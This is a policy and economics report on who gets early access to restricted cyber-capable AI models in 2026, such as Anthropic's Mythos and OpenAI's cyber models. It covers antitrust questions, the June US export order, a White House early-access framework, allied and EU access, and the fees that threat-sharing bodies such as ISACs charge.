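Security companies evidently expected access to be valuable. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Nikesh Arora, chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, wrote at the launch that Anthropic was helping ensure defenders had "the superior stack", meaning better technology than attackers had.

On 9 April, two days after the launch, shares in the partners CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell by 7.5% and 3.9%, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*. Zscaler and SentinelOne, which were not among the named partners, fell by 11.4% and 5.4%. CRN linked the sell-off to fears that AI would disrupt the whole industry. One day's prices for four companies can't show how much a partnership was worth, but being a partner did not prevent a fall in share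 price.

At first, the programme's terms also limited what a vendor could do with its access. Partners received Mythos Preview to work on their own and open-source software, so CrowdStrike could learn the model's strengths but could not simply resell it to customers. OpenAI was the first to let vendors use this kind of access for customers. In June it launched the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which lets participating vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in customer products and services, Axios reported.

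Anthropic followed in August, when it began building Mythos 5 into its security partners' products. Many of these partners already sold products based on its Opus models. Other vendors could register their interest. A start-up that had never worked with Anthropic therefore had to wait behind established firms, even if its product was better.

In June, Anthropic offered trusted security teams the tools it had developed to help Glasswing partners find flaws faster. Its *Defense at the pace threats now demand* also lists open-source reference tools that any security team can use. These tools give outsiders some of the partners' know-how but not access to the model.

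### A supplier that also competes

Anthropic sells security products as well as models. In February 2026 it released a preview of Claude Code Security, a feature that scans code for flaws. Quinn reported in *Claude's Security Plugin Sends Cyber Stocks Tumbling* that shares in CrowdStrike, Zscaler and SentinelOne then fell. Six months after the preview, Anthropic's Claude Security scanner began running on Mythos 5.

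| Date in 2026 | Time since Glasswing's launch | Who gained access | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Launch day | Glasswing partners, to Mythos Preview | $25 / $125 once credits ran out |
| 9 June | 63 days | Glasswing partners, to Mythos 5 | $10 / $50 |
| 21 August | 136 days | Claude Security customers, to scans by Mythos 5 | Standard usage rates |
| 6 October | 182 days | Security teams that pass vetting, to Mythos 5.1 | $10 / $50 for Fable 5.1, its public counterpart |
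| November | 7 months | Vetted users, to Mythos 5.2 | $8 / $40 |

For 46 days, from 21 August to 6 October, scanner makers outside Glasswing had no open route to apply for access to a Mythos model, while competing with an Anthropic scanner that ran on Mythos 5. Anthropic had a safety reason for the difference, because its scanner's customers could not prompt the model and a rival scanner maker would have needed to. But the restriction also favoured Anthropic's product.

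Access has become much cheaper. A scan that reads 100 million tokens and writes 10 million would have cost $3,750 at Mythos Preview's price and $1,500 at the June price listed in The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It would cost $1,200 at Anthropic's current price. The real saving depends on how many tokens each model needs for the same job.

Few early partners had to worry about the price. If the first 50 or so organisations had split Anthropic's $100 million of credits evenly, each would have had about $2 million, enough for more than 500 such scans. Excluded companies could not buy access in April, and open-source projects had to wait until August for a dedicated fund of $35 million in credits.

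Anthropic doesn't appear to charge extra for exclusive access now. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the public model at the same price as Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards and is limited to vetted users.

Claude Security's pricing may be a bigger problem for rivals. When Anthropic moved the scanner to Mythos 5, it charged customers only for the tokens they used. A competitor that builds a scanner on the same model also pays for tokens, so unless it gets a discount, it must charge more than Anthropic or make no profit. It can still compete by using fewer tokens or by offering something extra, such as help with repairs.

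Besanson (2026) modelled this conflict of interest mathematically in *The Inference Bottleneck*. Economists call it "foreclosure" when a supplier weakens its rivals by using its control over something they need. A developer that gives its rivals worse service wins some of their customers, but it loses fees when rivals shrink or switch to another supplier. Foreclosure pays only if the profit from the customers it wins exceeds the fees it loses. By Besanson's figures, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses and developers using its models, so Anthropic has a lot to lose by driving those customers away.

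Keeping a whole model from rivals can weaken them more than slow service does, because they cannot make up for it with better engineering. Besanson measures this with two numbers. One is exclusivity, the share of paying customers who cannot use the restricted model. The other is the tier gap, which shows how much better that model is than the public one:

*tier gap = (restricted score − public score) ÷ restricted score.*

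The incentive to foreclose grows with either the tier gap or exclusivity, provided the other is above zero. Besanson estimated the tier gap at 0.25 to 0.40 for cybersecurity. Test results in Mosk's paper support this estimate. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and Anthropic's public Opus 4.8 scored 38.1, a gap of 0.33 relative to the higher score. Besanson put exclusivity at 0.95, which looks low by his own definition, since Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers and only about 50 organisations had access.

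The product of the two numbers exceeds 0.2, the level at which Besanson would have regulators look more closely. He still concluded that Glasswing met his conditions for a genuine safety restriction, because Anthropic had explained its purpose, admitted competitors such as Google and Microsoft, and committed to a wider release. This seems generous, since his own rule requires a programme to include everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and Singh pointed out that smaller security firms were missing. Besanson also assumes a single AI supplier in his model, which probably overstates Anthropic's power while OpenAI sells an alternative.

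### Is Glasswing an illegal agreement?

Singh argues that Glasswing could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 1 applies only to concerted action, meaning two or more independent firms acting together. She sees two possible violations.

In an information exchange, competitors tell each other things they would normally keep private. This can be illegal even if nobody agrees on a price, because firms that know each other's plans may compete less. Singh worries that 40 powerful companies sharing technical data and "best practices" could align their behaviour, and that their practices could become industry standards that newcomers struggle to meet.

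A concerted refusal to deal, or group boycott, is an agreement among firms not to do business with someone. Some boycotts are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without considering their effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

The boycott argument has a serious weakness, because it requires an agreement about whom to exclude. Mosk writes that Anthropic chose which organisations received access, and Singh offers no evidence that the partners helped make that choice. Each partner signed a contract with Anthropic, but agreeing to use a model does not mean agreeing to keep it from others. The argument would be much stronger if, for instance, CrowdStrike had made the exclusion of its smaller rivals a condition of joining.

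The partners influenced one restriction. Anthropic said they had asked for confidentiality terms at the outset because they worried about sharing sensitive findings and becoming targets. Before Anthropic relaxed those terms, they could have kept useful warnings from competitors.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also lets companies share information about threats, vulnerabilities and defences for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. It does not protect boycotts, price-fixing or exchanges of customer lists and business plans. Congress let the act lapse in October 2025 and then revived it only temporarily, so a company should check that it is in force before relying on it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust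 concerns.

If a court found an agreement and applied the rule of reason, the companies could offer an efficiency defence, arguing that the programme made software better or cheaper. Their opponents could reply that a less restrictive programme would have achieved the same. The defence has to be about competition, and in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. Anthropic would therefore do better to argue that early access improved products that millions of people use than to argue that competition itself was too dangerous.

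Singh suggests asking for official advice in advance. The Justice Department can state in a business review letter whether it currently intends to challenge a planned collaboration. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it did so quickly for medical suppliers working together on protective equipment. A letter for Glasswing could limit what partners tell each other and how long access stays exclusive, and specify whether partners may use the model to improve their commercial products. The letter would make later enforcement less likely but would not rule it out.

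### What if Anthropic decided alone?

If Anthropic alone decided who got access, Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolisation, is more relevant. *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022) sets out the default rule that a firm acting alone may refuse to deal with its rivals. Such a refusal becomes unlawful when a dominant firm uses it to monopolise a market.

Apple recently benefited from this rule after it stopped sharing data from an old heart-rate algorithm with outside app developers. Network Law Review's *Antidote 9* explains that a federal appeals court found Apple's decision did not fall within the rule's narrow exceptions. Like Anthropic, Apple controlled something that other developers wanted for their own products.

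One exception comes from a 1985 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a ski company that had stopped offering a joint lift ticket with its smaller rival. Excluded security vendors would struggle to use this precedent, because Anthropic had never supplied them with Mythos and was gradually admitting more companies.

Companies can't always count on the rule. Kades, a Justice Department official, complained in a speech that defendants quote only part of the leading Supreme Court opinion, and stressed that a refusal meant to create or maintain a monopoly may be illegal. Koenig (2025) reported in *Big Tech's Refusal-To-Deal Defense Hits A Wall* that judges had rejected attempts by Apple, Google and others to recast claims about locked-in customers as refusals to deal.

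It is also unclear how much a good reason for refusing would help. An appeals court let the advertising company Viamedia's refusal-to-deal claim against Comcast proceed even though Comcast offered business justifications. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comcast Corp. v. Viamedia*, Comcast argued that other appeals courts would have dismissed the claim, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021. Anthropic's safety argument might therefore end a lawsuit early in one part of the country but fail to prevent a trial in another.

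A plaintiff would first have to show that Anthropic had monopoly power. Besanson put its share of business use of AI models at 32%, which is ahead of OpenAI's 25% and Google's 20% but far too low to show monopoly power. Its share of a narrower market, such as models that can write advanced exploits, might have been much higher in April. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 on ExploitBench, well behind Mythos Preview and slightly ahead of Opus 4.8.

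### What have regulators done?

No competition authority appears to have acted against Glasswing. The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. But *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) describes an inquiry into consumer harm, with questions about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy.

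Four consumers filed a Section 1 lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their models. This is a different complaint from Singh's. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs treat the companies' public discussion of an antitrust waiver as evidence that they knew the risk. If courts accept this reasoning, companies may hesitate to ask for the kind of guidance Singh recommends.

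American antitrust enforcers have not settled on a general policy. In February the Justice Department and the FTC invited comments on new guidance for collaborations between competitors. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

European law might be less favourable to Anthropic. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids a dominant firm to abuse its position. Under the *Bronner* test, an outright refusal to supply is usually abusive only if rivals cannot do without the input, the refusal would eliminate competition and it has no objective justification. But Kloub and Dainesi Signoret explain in *Refusal to Deal in the European Union* that a dominant firm can break the law by delaying or degrading access even if these conditions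 are not met.

European authorities have also acted on AI. Italy's competition authority investigated Meta for giving its AI assistant a prominent place in WhatsApp, then widened the case to cover new terms that could restrict rival chatbots. The European Commission also examined the terms, according to Network Law Review's *Competition Stories Two*.

The price of Claude Security would probably also matter more in Europe than in America. A margin squeeze occurs when a supplier leaves too small a gap between what it charges rivals for an input and what it charges its own customers for the finished product. The European Commission (2026) covers margin squeezes and access restrictions in separate sections of its guidelines of 3 September. In America, the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that a supplier with no duty to deal with its rivals is not liable for a margin squeeze unless its retail prices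 are predatory.

Anthropic would still have good defences in Europe. A complainant would have to prove that Anthropic was dominant, which is difficult with a 32% market share, and Anthropic could cite safety as an objective justification.

### Has early access changed the market?

Excluded companies soon had alternatives. OpenAI widened its own programme a week after Glasswing began, though it kept its more permissive model for a smaller vetted group. From late August, anyone could build a product on GLM-5.3. Security teams could apply for a Mythos model after six months. A partner's security fixes also protect its customers, including smaller competitors that run Windows or rent servers from Amazon.

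But a temporary head start can have lasting effects. Companies often sign security contracts for a year or more, so a vendor that wins a customer with a better product in September may keep that customer after its rivals catch up. Early partners' access also lasted longer. Cisco was among the early testers who kept Mythos Preview in June when an American export order cut off other versions, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

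No published study appears to have measured whether partners won more contracts, gained market share or made it harder for new firms to enter. Mosk's data cover flaws, not sales. His closest evidence is that the outside researchers were as likely to be active after the launch as before it. He did not measure their earnings, which may have fallen.

Besanson proposes testing whether restricted access is dividing the market. If it is, the capabilities available to partners and to other customers should form two separate groups with little between them. Researchers could run that test now, but any effect on sales will take longer to appear. Vendors have been able to build Mythos into their products only since August, and many of the customers they might win or lose will not renew their contracts until 2027.

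## Do favoured governments get access first?

Governments have wanted access to these programmes as much as companies have. The NSA, which breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, was one of the first agencies known to have used Mythos Preview. On 19 April, twelve days after Project Glasswing began, Axios reported that the agency had the model, citing two anonymous sources. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which was then trying to cut ties with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the department had labelled it a "supply chain risk".

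CISA, which helps protect America's civilian networks, still had no access to Mythos Preview on 21 April, two sources told Axios, although Anthropic had briefed it on the model's abilities. CISA would score high on the researchers' test of criticality because power companies and banks look to it for advice on which threats to tackle first. It might score lower on maturity because it had lost more than a third of its workforce, but nobody has established that this caused the delay. CISA got the model around 10 June, according to unnamed sources quoted in DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), but it still lacked clear guidance from the White House. Officials there had discussed having CISA coordinate Mythos scans across federal agencies, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026).

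The table lists governments and foreign institutions that reportedly received restricted models in 2026.

| Date | Who | Model | Who decided | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 19 April | NSA | Mythos Preview | Apparently Anthropic | Anonymous sources |
| By 19 April | UK AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview | Apparently Anthropic | Statements by British agencies |
| By 21 April | CAISI, the US testing centre | Mythos Preview | Apparently Anthropic | Press report, no named source |
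| By early June | Some UK financial institutions | Mythos Preview | Not public | Press report, no named source |
| About 10 June | CISA | Mythos Preview | Anthropic, after talks with US officials | Anonymous sources |
| June | NATO | Mythos, version unclear | Not public | Press reports |
| 26 June | Selected US companies and agencies | Mythos 5 | US government | Anthropic's statement, but anonymous source for the number |
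| By 1 July | European Commission | GPT-5.5-Cyber | OpenAI | Commission spokesperson |
| By 10 September | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos 5 | Anthropic, with an unclear US role | Commission spokesperson |
| 30 November | Verified US public-sector defenders | Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Anthropic's announcement |

American agencies and Britain's institute had Mythos Preview within two weeks of the launch. ENISA, the EU's agency, got a Mythos model after 156 days. By then anyone could download GLM-5.3, so ENISA had missed most of the original head start.

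### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later, the US government sent the company a letter telling it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the ban applied inside and outside the United States and included the company's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the letter came from the Commerce Department.

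Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. An online service usually has a customer's email address and payment card on file, but not their nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls to check nationality.

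The order did not cover older models. Early Glasswing partners such as Cisco kept Mythos Preview, and CISA apparently still had it five days later. But the order also took Mythos 5 away from parts of the NSA, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, though one source thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that those who lost Mythos included the NSA's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses. Only a week before the order, the president had told national security agencies in a memorandum to make the best models widely available to their staff.

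The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the government's concern. Officials reportedly believed that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. That does not explain why they also banned Mythos 5, because Anthropic had already lifted that model's cyber safeguards for vetted partners. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the administration also feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse the models. That fear could apply to both models.

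Amazon seems to have warned the government. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that a call from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and worries about Chinese access to Mythos reportedly panicked the administration. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) attributes the original finding to Amazon's researchers. Amazon was a Glasswing launch partner, so the warning apparently came from a member of the programme. It is unclear what, if anything, Jassy asked the government to do.

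Anthropic objected that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting its product back, but many people outside the company agreed with it.

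On Sunday 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, sent an open letter to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. The letter, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" according to SC Media, had more than 40 signatories by that evening and nearly 150 by Tuesday. They included Katie Moussouris, who later warned about Gold Eagle, and the chief executive of the security company Sophos. The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, partly because the abilities that worried the government were not unique to Anthropic's models (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*).

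The signatories were right that withdrawing Fable would not stop attackers from doing ordinary bug-finding. But Mythos Preview had been clearly better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits on ExploitBench, so an unrestricted Mythos was not harmless just because rival models existed. Some signatories also ran companies that stood to benefit from such models. Their complaint about process is more convincing, because a security team can't plan around a ban that comes without warning or a stated reason.

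The legal basis was doubtful too. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog called these rules a strained fit for models, because the sensitive answers a foreign user might someday obtain don't exist until someone asks for them. The Commerce Department had also rescinded a rule in May 2025 that would have created an export category for model weights.

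Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said the government's feud with Anthropic made its motive hard to judge. But if officials only wanted to hurt the company, they probably wouldn't have cleared Mythos 5 for other users two weeks later.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. A source told Reuters there were more than 100, including many large companies. Fatimah noted that the administration had not explained how it chose them. No foreign organisation was included. The ban applied to Britain even though it had received early access to Mythos Preview. The British prime minister's office had already asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026).

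The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic added more safeguards before Fable returned on 1 July, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The company also promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release, Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

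### Did Europe need Washington's permission?

Europe was already having difficulty getting access before the export order. The Next Web reported that Anthropic and the European Commission held four or five meetings after Mythos appeared, but the talks stalled, and Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May to press their case. On 1 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that Anthropic would admit ENISA to Glasswing.

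A source at ENISA told Agence Europe that nobody had confirmed the arrangement and that the two sides were still discussing how to make access secure, although some later reports treated the offer as if ENISA already had access. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, they also had to agree how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. Europe's own conditions therefore caused some of the delay.

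OpenAI moved faster than Anthropic to offer the EU access. The privacy association IAPP reported that George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led OpenAI's talks with the EU, wrote to the Commission offering access and began contacting member states. A week earlier, Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI had a commercial reason to look more helpful than its rival, but it followed through on the offer. On 1 July, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the EU had GPT-5.5-Cyber and was still seeking Anthropic's Mythos.

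OpenAI also reportedly gave nine British banks access to its cyber model while they lacked Mythos. The Next Web reported around the start of June that British financial institutions had recently received Mythos, but it did not name them or say how many there were. Those institutions would have waited up to two months longer than JPMorganChase, a launch partner.

Some reports also claimed that the Commission would need US permission to use Mythos. This was true of Mythos 5 from 12 to 30 June, because the order barred all foreign nationals and only the American government could lift it. The EU approached Washington during that period, as The Next Web reported on 25 June. But before the order the Commission had negotiated directly with Anthropic, and the day after the order ended Regnier spoke of intensifying those discussions.

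Washington may still have influenced the later talks, and Techzine writes that it obstructed them. But no published rule required the Commission to get American approval once the controls had ended. According to MLex's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, which it can use only for defence. Anthropic had released the newer Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners nine days earlier.

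NATO's access is the least certain. Techzine lists it as a member of Glasswing, while The Next Web wrote that the June order had cut off both NATO and ENISA. The same article said that Anthropic had been negotiating ENISA's access days before the order, so ENISA may not have had access yet, and the claim about NATO may also be wrong.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

On 2 June, ten days before the export order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which sets up a voluntary system for early access. Agencies must devise a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

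A developer can offer the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose those partners together. American agencies therefore come before Apple, Microsoft and any ally by design. The order does not mention allied governments. It states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence for new models.

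If a developer delays other defenders' access by 30 days so that the government can go first, those defenders lose about a sixth of a six-month head start. The government's 30 days need not delay them if its tests fit into time the developer would have spent on its own checks.

Early government access also creates another place secrets can leak from. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that concentrating model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. It also noted that the order provides no new money. This weakens one of the order's better ideas, having CISA help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate.

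The White House influenced access before the order existed. In the spring it rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. They also worried about security, especially after outsiders got into Mythos Preview in April, as The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* explains. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, after weeks of work with the government and others.

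The first visible use of the new arrangements came on 26 June when, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, described the partners as vetted by the government, but OpenAI's own wording leaves open whether officials chose the partners or only saw the list. Sam Altman seemed to think the government's role was more than a formality, writing that he did not "like the idea of the government picking the customers". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

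Later that month, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relayed the report and included a White House official's denial that the government approved AI releases. The official said companies took part voluntarily.

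The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the system is voluntary in name only. The left-leaning think tank is a regular critic of Trump, but the order of events supports its argument. According to Politico, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and Anthropic's chief executive resisted. Anthropic then received the export order. Two weeks later OpenAI agreed to delay its own release. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but it had just seen that a company that refused a request could be given an order instead.

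Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to it at a White House meeting. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models but not open ones. During the government's review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. These are sensible protections against theft. But the government also encouraged companies to send models nearly ready for release, which may leave little time to fix a serious problem.

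The framework's definition of a trusted partner remains secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process could tell whether a foreign government would qualify. The EU declined to comment, and Britain did not reply. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups called for publication in September, and noted that open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's critique, asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* whether the framework stopped developers from sharing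 models with foreign governments.

Secrecy about the tests is easier to defend than secrecy about the partners. Publishing the tests could reveal which attacks American agencies fear most. An attacker would learn much less from the criteria for choosing partners, and publishing them would let a rejected hospital or ally see whether the government had treated it fairly. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a president who secretly approves one political party for early access before an election and excludes the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but if the rules were secret, the excluded party might never find out.

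### Should allies come first?

The best security argument for preferring allies is that a foreign intelligence agency might keep the flaws it finds secret and use them to spy on Americans. The United States has more reason to trust the British agencies it already shares intelligence with than a government that spies on it. Trust may also make it easier to get an honest answer when a login leaks.

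An American developer can sue an American customer that breaks its contract, but would find it much harder to enforce the same contract against a foreign ministry. Foreign law may also require companies to report what they find, a concern that led Microsoft to limit its early warnings. On legal control alone, a friendly country with intrusive reporting laws might be a worse partner than a less friendly country without them.

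These arguments support checking foreign applicants carefully, but they do not justify the June order, which treated a British hospital, a Chinese spy and a French engineer at Anthropic the same way.

One argument against a strict preference for allies is that everyone uses much of the same software, so a nationality test would exclude some of the people best placed to protect American computers. The OpenBSD project is based in Canada, the maintainer of curl is Swedish, and the researcher who demonstrated the main SharePoint flaw worked for a Vietnamese company.

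Harm from a weakness in an excluded country can also spread to other countries. In 2017 attackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it crippled companies around the world. Defenders are more likely to examine software used in their own country, and American access to a better bug-finder would have helped only if someone in America had thought to examine a Ukrainian accounting program.

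Shared software reduces the harm of exclusion, because a ministry in Nairobi gets the same Windows patches as one in London. Exclusion matters most for software that only one country uses, and for badly configured systems. A developer could offer to share findings instead of the model, but a government may reasonably refuse to let a foreign company scan its tax system, and would then need a model it can run itself.

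Allies also want a say in the rules. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be included in the process so that countries apply similar standards instead of having them imposed. The UAE would benefit from this, but the argument is sound, because allies that don't know the conditions for access can't improve their security to meet them and can only lobby.

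### Digital sovereignty

The June order gave supporters of digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the technology it depends on, a much better example. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complained that ENISA had spent weeks asking a private American company for a place in Glasswing, and that the United States could then block access overnight. It wants the EU's AI Office to be able to test models' hacking abilities itself rather than rely on what developers report. This would help the EU judge open-weight models straight away, but the office would still need access to closed American models to test them.

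*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes the broader criticism that treating access as a matter of national security moves the decision out of open politics. This concern applies to Britain as well as America, because Britain's spies had access through the AI Security Institute while most of its public services had none.

When members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic, the company sent a representative named Greenberg instead of the policy chief they had asked for. He said Anthropic would keep working with the US government on a framework to give customers and other governments predictability, according to IAPP. The company could offer little more, because it cannot promise European customers uninterrupted access while a US department can order it to cut them off.

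European governments have continued to work with the United States despite this. In late June the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of AI hardware and critical minerals, when the export order was still in force or had just been relaxed. The EU also planned a technology dialogue with Washington on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. But Regnier told reporters that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

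A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere described the emerging policy to Axios as working with American suppliers where possible and building around them elsewhere. Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so it benefits if governments adopt that policy. In *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy also linked the American rules to other countries' AI sovereignty, noting that a supposedly voluntary system had shaped the release of two of the most powerful models within weeks.

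Building a rival to Mythos would take years and a lot of money, but a government can download an open-weight model today. The strongest open models are Chinese, and RANE warned that American restrictions could help Chinese developers sell more of their models abroad. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made a similar complaint in July, when a Chinese model matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one test. A ministry that runs GLM-5.3 on its own computers doesn't have to send its code to China or ask Washington for permission. Its cyber defenders would be some months behind those with the best closed models, but no foreign government could cut off their access.

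## What do membership fees do to threat-information sharing?

A price can exclude defenders as effectively as a nationality rule. Industries share threat information through membership bodies called ISACs, which have charged for access for more than twenty years. Their experience shows what happens when defenders have to pay for early warnings.

FS-ISAC, the financial industry's body for sharing threat information, dates from 1999. When a member bank spots an attack, it can submit what it knows, such as the internet addresses the attacker used. Software extracts these clues and checks them against other sources, analysts assess the report, and other members get an alert that does not name the bank. Members also get analysts' reports, regular briefings, access to a private chat system and places in working groups.

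FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* let a member share an alert only with its own staff who need it and with contractors who are required to protect it, unless the sender marks it otherwise. A bank therefore can't forward most warnings to a small lender outside the group, even though an extra copy costs nothing.

### What does a higher fee buy?

Health-ISAC, which serves hospitals, drug makers and other health organisations, publishes its fees. The last column of the table below shows each fee divided by the highest revenue in its band.

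| Annual revenue | Annual fee | Fee per $1 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | $2,400 | $24 |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $10,000 | $10 |
| $1 to $5 billion | $15,000 | $3 |
| $5 to $10 billion | $20,000 | $2 |
| $10 to $15 billion | $30,000 | $2 |
| $15 to $25 billion | $45,000 | $1.80 |
| $25 to $50 billion | $65,000 | $1.30 |
| $50 to $100 billion | $80,000 | $0.80 |
| Over $100 billion | $95,000 | $0.95 or less |

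Every tier gets the same benefits, so a company that pays $95,000 gets no faster or fuller information than a clinic that pays $2,400. But the clinic pays far more for its size. A clinic in the lowest band with revenue of $5 million pays $480 per million dollars of revenue.

FS-ISAC publishes what each tier receives but not its fees. It sets fees by a firm's exposure to cyber risk, using measures such as assets, revenue and number of clearing customers (FS-ISAC, 2023).

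| FS-ISAC tier | User accounts for the alert system | Automated feed | Monthly meeting of security chiefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (the highest) | Unlimited | Included | Yes |
| 1 to 3 | 50 to 100 | Included | Yes |
| 4 to 6 | 4 to 25 | Extra fee | No |
| Two lowest | 1 or 3 | Not listed | No |

According to FS-ISAC, all membership tiers get analysts' reports and notices of critical vulnerabilities. Many of the benefits added in the top tiers are extra services, such as more conference passes. However, the operating rules let FS-ISAC restrict some alerts by tier, and they don't specify how often it does so.

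The automated feed also lets larger members respond faster. A big bank's security software can receive an attacker's address and block it within moments. A small bank with one account has to wait for an employee to read the alert and enter the address by hand, which could take days if that employee is on holiday.

American banks and credit unions with less than $1 billion in assets can choose a more basic arrangement where they receive only the most critical notices and don't use the members' platforms. CU Times (2004) described a similar option, a free package with critical alerts by email. Paid packages then ranged from $750 to $49,950 a year.

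### What happened when MS-ISAC began charging?

MS-ISAC serves American state and local governments and public bodies such as schools, libraries and hospitals. Federal money let them join free for about two decades. In March 2025 the federal government cancelled funding for much of MS-ISAC's work, including threat analysis and incident response, and the remaining support ended on 30 September. The federal government argued that MS-ISAC duplicated other federal programmes, according to Government Technology's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*.

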